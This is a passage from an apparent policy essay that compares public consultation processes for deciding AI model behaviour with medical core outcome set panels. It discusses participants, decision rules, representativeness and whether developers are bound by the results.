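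HABERMOLT, a public website launched by 2026, goes further by having AI agents take part on people's behalf. Each agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and can then join discussions without the user (Low, Duys and colleagues, *HABERMOLT*, 2026). Agents propose and rank statements, and the site picks a winner with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements to see which one more agents prefer. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them an action that may have misrepresented them.

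Agents' opinions were more alike when written from memory alone than when written after an interview on the topic, with average similarity of 0.745 and 0.649 respectively, on a scale where 1 means the same. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the finding that simulated panels agree too easily. An agent that doesn't know what its user thinks about monitoring may give the model's usual answer.

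### Asking people who should act

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, asked who should do what about ten harms that AI could cause in news media. Participants read short stories that GPT-4 had written about the harms and suggested people or organisations that could prevent them. They made about 48 suggestions per harm. The researchers merged similar suggestions and removed those that couldn't become policy, such as families holding interventions for relatives addicted to AI content, which left 228 in total.

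A second group of participants rated how much they agreed with each suggestion and, separately, how much priority it deserved. An AI panel could also collect both ratings, since people may all agree that an assistant shouldn't lecture them but still want testers to look for false information first.

The participants had no say in which harms they discussed. The researchers ranked possible harms using scores from their earlier work, and gave severity twice the weight of any other factor. One researcher then decided, perhaps with good reason, to replace three of the top ten harms with three that seemed easier to address through policy. Changing job roles was among the harms removed, and overreliance on AI was among those added.

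### The processes side by side

The table compares a typical core outcome set with four of these processes. The example for Weval is its test for political bias.

| | Core outcome set | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 survey | Weval's political bias test | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object decided | What every trial should measure | How a model should behave | How a model should behave | What counts as bias in a test | Wording of a shared position |
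| Participants | Patients, clinicians, researchers | 1,002 US adults | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | About 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives | 5,734 people across the research |
| Information given | Plain descriptions of each outcome | Instructions and example statements | Prompts, each with four answers | No details published in the review | A question and draft statements |
| Feedback | Ratings from earlier rounds | Other people's statements | No second round | No details published in the review | Drafts revised after criticism |
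| Rule | Often 70% of each group | Agreement multiplied across groups, up to 95 ideas | Company review of proposed changes | Over 70% consensus reported, no cut-off given | AI drafts, which participants judge |
| Treatment of dissent | Meeting, middle tier or removal | Low score removes a statement | Mostly left for future research | No details published in the review | Criticism goes into the next draft |
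| Binding effect | Usually voluntary | One experimental model | Some changes to the Model Spec | Developers may use the test | None |

The public processes recruited more people than most medical panels that develop core outcome sets, but they usually asked each person only once, whereas panel members answer several times and often meet afterwards. Only the panels have specialists and the people affected vote separately on the same list.

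### Criticisms and replies

Critics often complain that companies control the agenda. OpenAI chose the prompts for its survey, produced the answers and decided which changes to adopt. Its 2023 exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project had an outside organiser, but the organisers still removed a statement that humankind shouldn't be "dabbling in AI AT ALL" because nobody could act on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* extends the criticism to research. AI companies have funded work on random selection and deliberation, and the article calls for a broader agenda that includes whether AI will make democracies more or less stable.

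*Experimental Publics*, about public exercises to find faults in AI systems, draws a related distinction between instrumental and deliberative feedback. People who try to break a chatbot may help its developer without having any say in what the developer does next.

Every process needs limits, however. Participants developing a core outcome set for arthritis, for example, vote only on which outcomes to measure. Participants can also get past the limits. In 2023, they put regulation near the top of a list meant for evaluations. Who sets the scope and whether outsiders can see what the organisers removed matter more. An independent organiser, a steering group that includes users and a published list of rejected items would answer much of the complaint.

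Critics can also object that the samples are unrepresentative. Huang and colleagues excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, after trials without this filter produced poor data. OpenAI required participants to read English. In the Global Dialogues, 67% of people said they used AI for emotional support at least monthly. If the same were true of all adults worldwide, nearly four billion people would be doing so, which isn't plausible, so the sample must lean towards heavy AI users.

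Medical panels are hardly more representative, since many of their patients are volunteers from patient groups. For drawing up a long list, variety matters more than exact proportions, because one person can point out a behaviour that everyone else has missed. Proportions matter when organisers report a figure, such as 70% of users wanting a test. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) shows that large representative samples are possible. It surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the responses of current models. So if organisers ask people to choose between answers written by a model, the answer many of them want may not be among the options.

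The objection that developers aren't bound by the results is harder to answer. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* said that the 2023 results would inform model evaluations and release criteria. In its published response, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, but it mostly described work already under way and set no date for a new test. Its September 2026 system card includes tests of emotional reliance, but that is a narrower problem, and nothing shows that the exercise led to those tests. The Collective Intelligence Project also says that its Weval tests influenced how developers tuned and released models in 2025, but it doesn't name a decision that changed.

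Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that people's satisfaction with a deliberation often depends on whether they expect someone to act on it, and advises organisers to plan for results from the start. OpenAI changed its Model Spec after the 2025 survey, which is more than many consultations achieve. Core outcome sets are usually voluntary too, and trial teams have ignored many of them.

Making the public's choices fully binding would cause other problems. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to setting norms for safety and responsibility, but not to diagnosing technical incidents, partly because the necessary information may be dangerous to share. By the same reasoning, the public could decide that models should be tested for deceiving users, while specialists decide how to detect it. A developer could agree beforehand to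 run each chosen test by a certain date or explain publicly why it hadn't.

### What each tradition could borrow

The AI processes could set the decision rule in advance, as is usual in medicine. Huang and colleagues based their cut-off on the length of Anthropic's constitution. This kept it independent of the votes, but a shorter constitution would have excluded some of the public's ideas. OpenAI published no threshold for its internal review. A company that keeps the final decision could still state beforehand how much public support would lead to a change and what reasons would justify refusing one.

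A second round would also help by letting participants rate each other's suggestions and correct the organisers' summaries, as in a Delphi survey. Safety researchers and other specialists could rate the same list as a separate group, so the organisers could see where their ratings differ from users'.

Medicine could make more use of open submission and of choices between pairs. Ratings don't help shorten a list when patients rate nearly every outcome critical, but a patient choosing between two outcomes must favour one. A list of 50 items has 1,225 possible pairs. If 400 users each made 30 choices, every pair would get about ten votes, which is enough for a reasonable overall ranking. Pairwise choices can't show whether the top items are important in themselves, so the organisers would still need to have those items rated on a scale.

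An alignment project could combine these methods. Users would submit complaints about chat assistants and vote on each other's, and the organisers would turn the most common ones into candidate behaviours for a Delphi survey. Once the panel had settled the list, people in different countries could write test conversations for each behaviour on a platform like Weval, using definitions the panel had approved.
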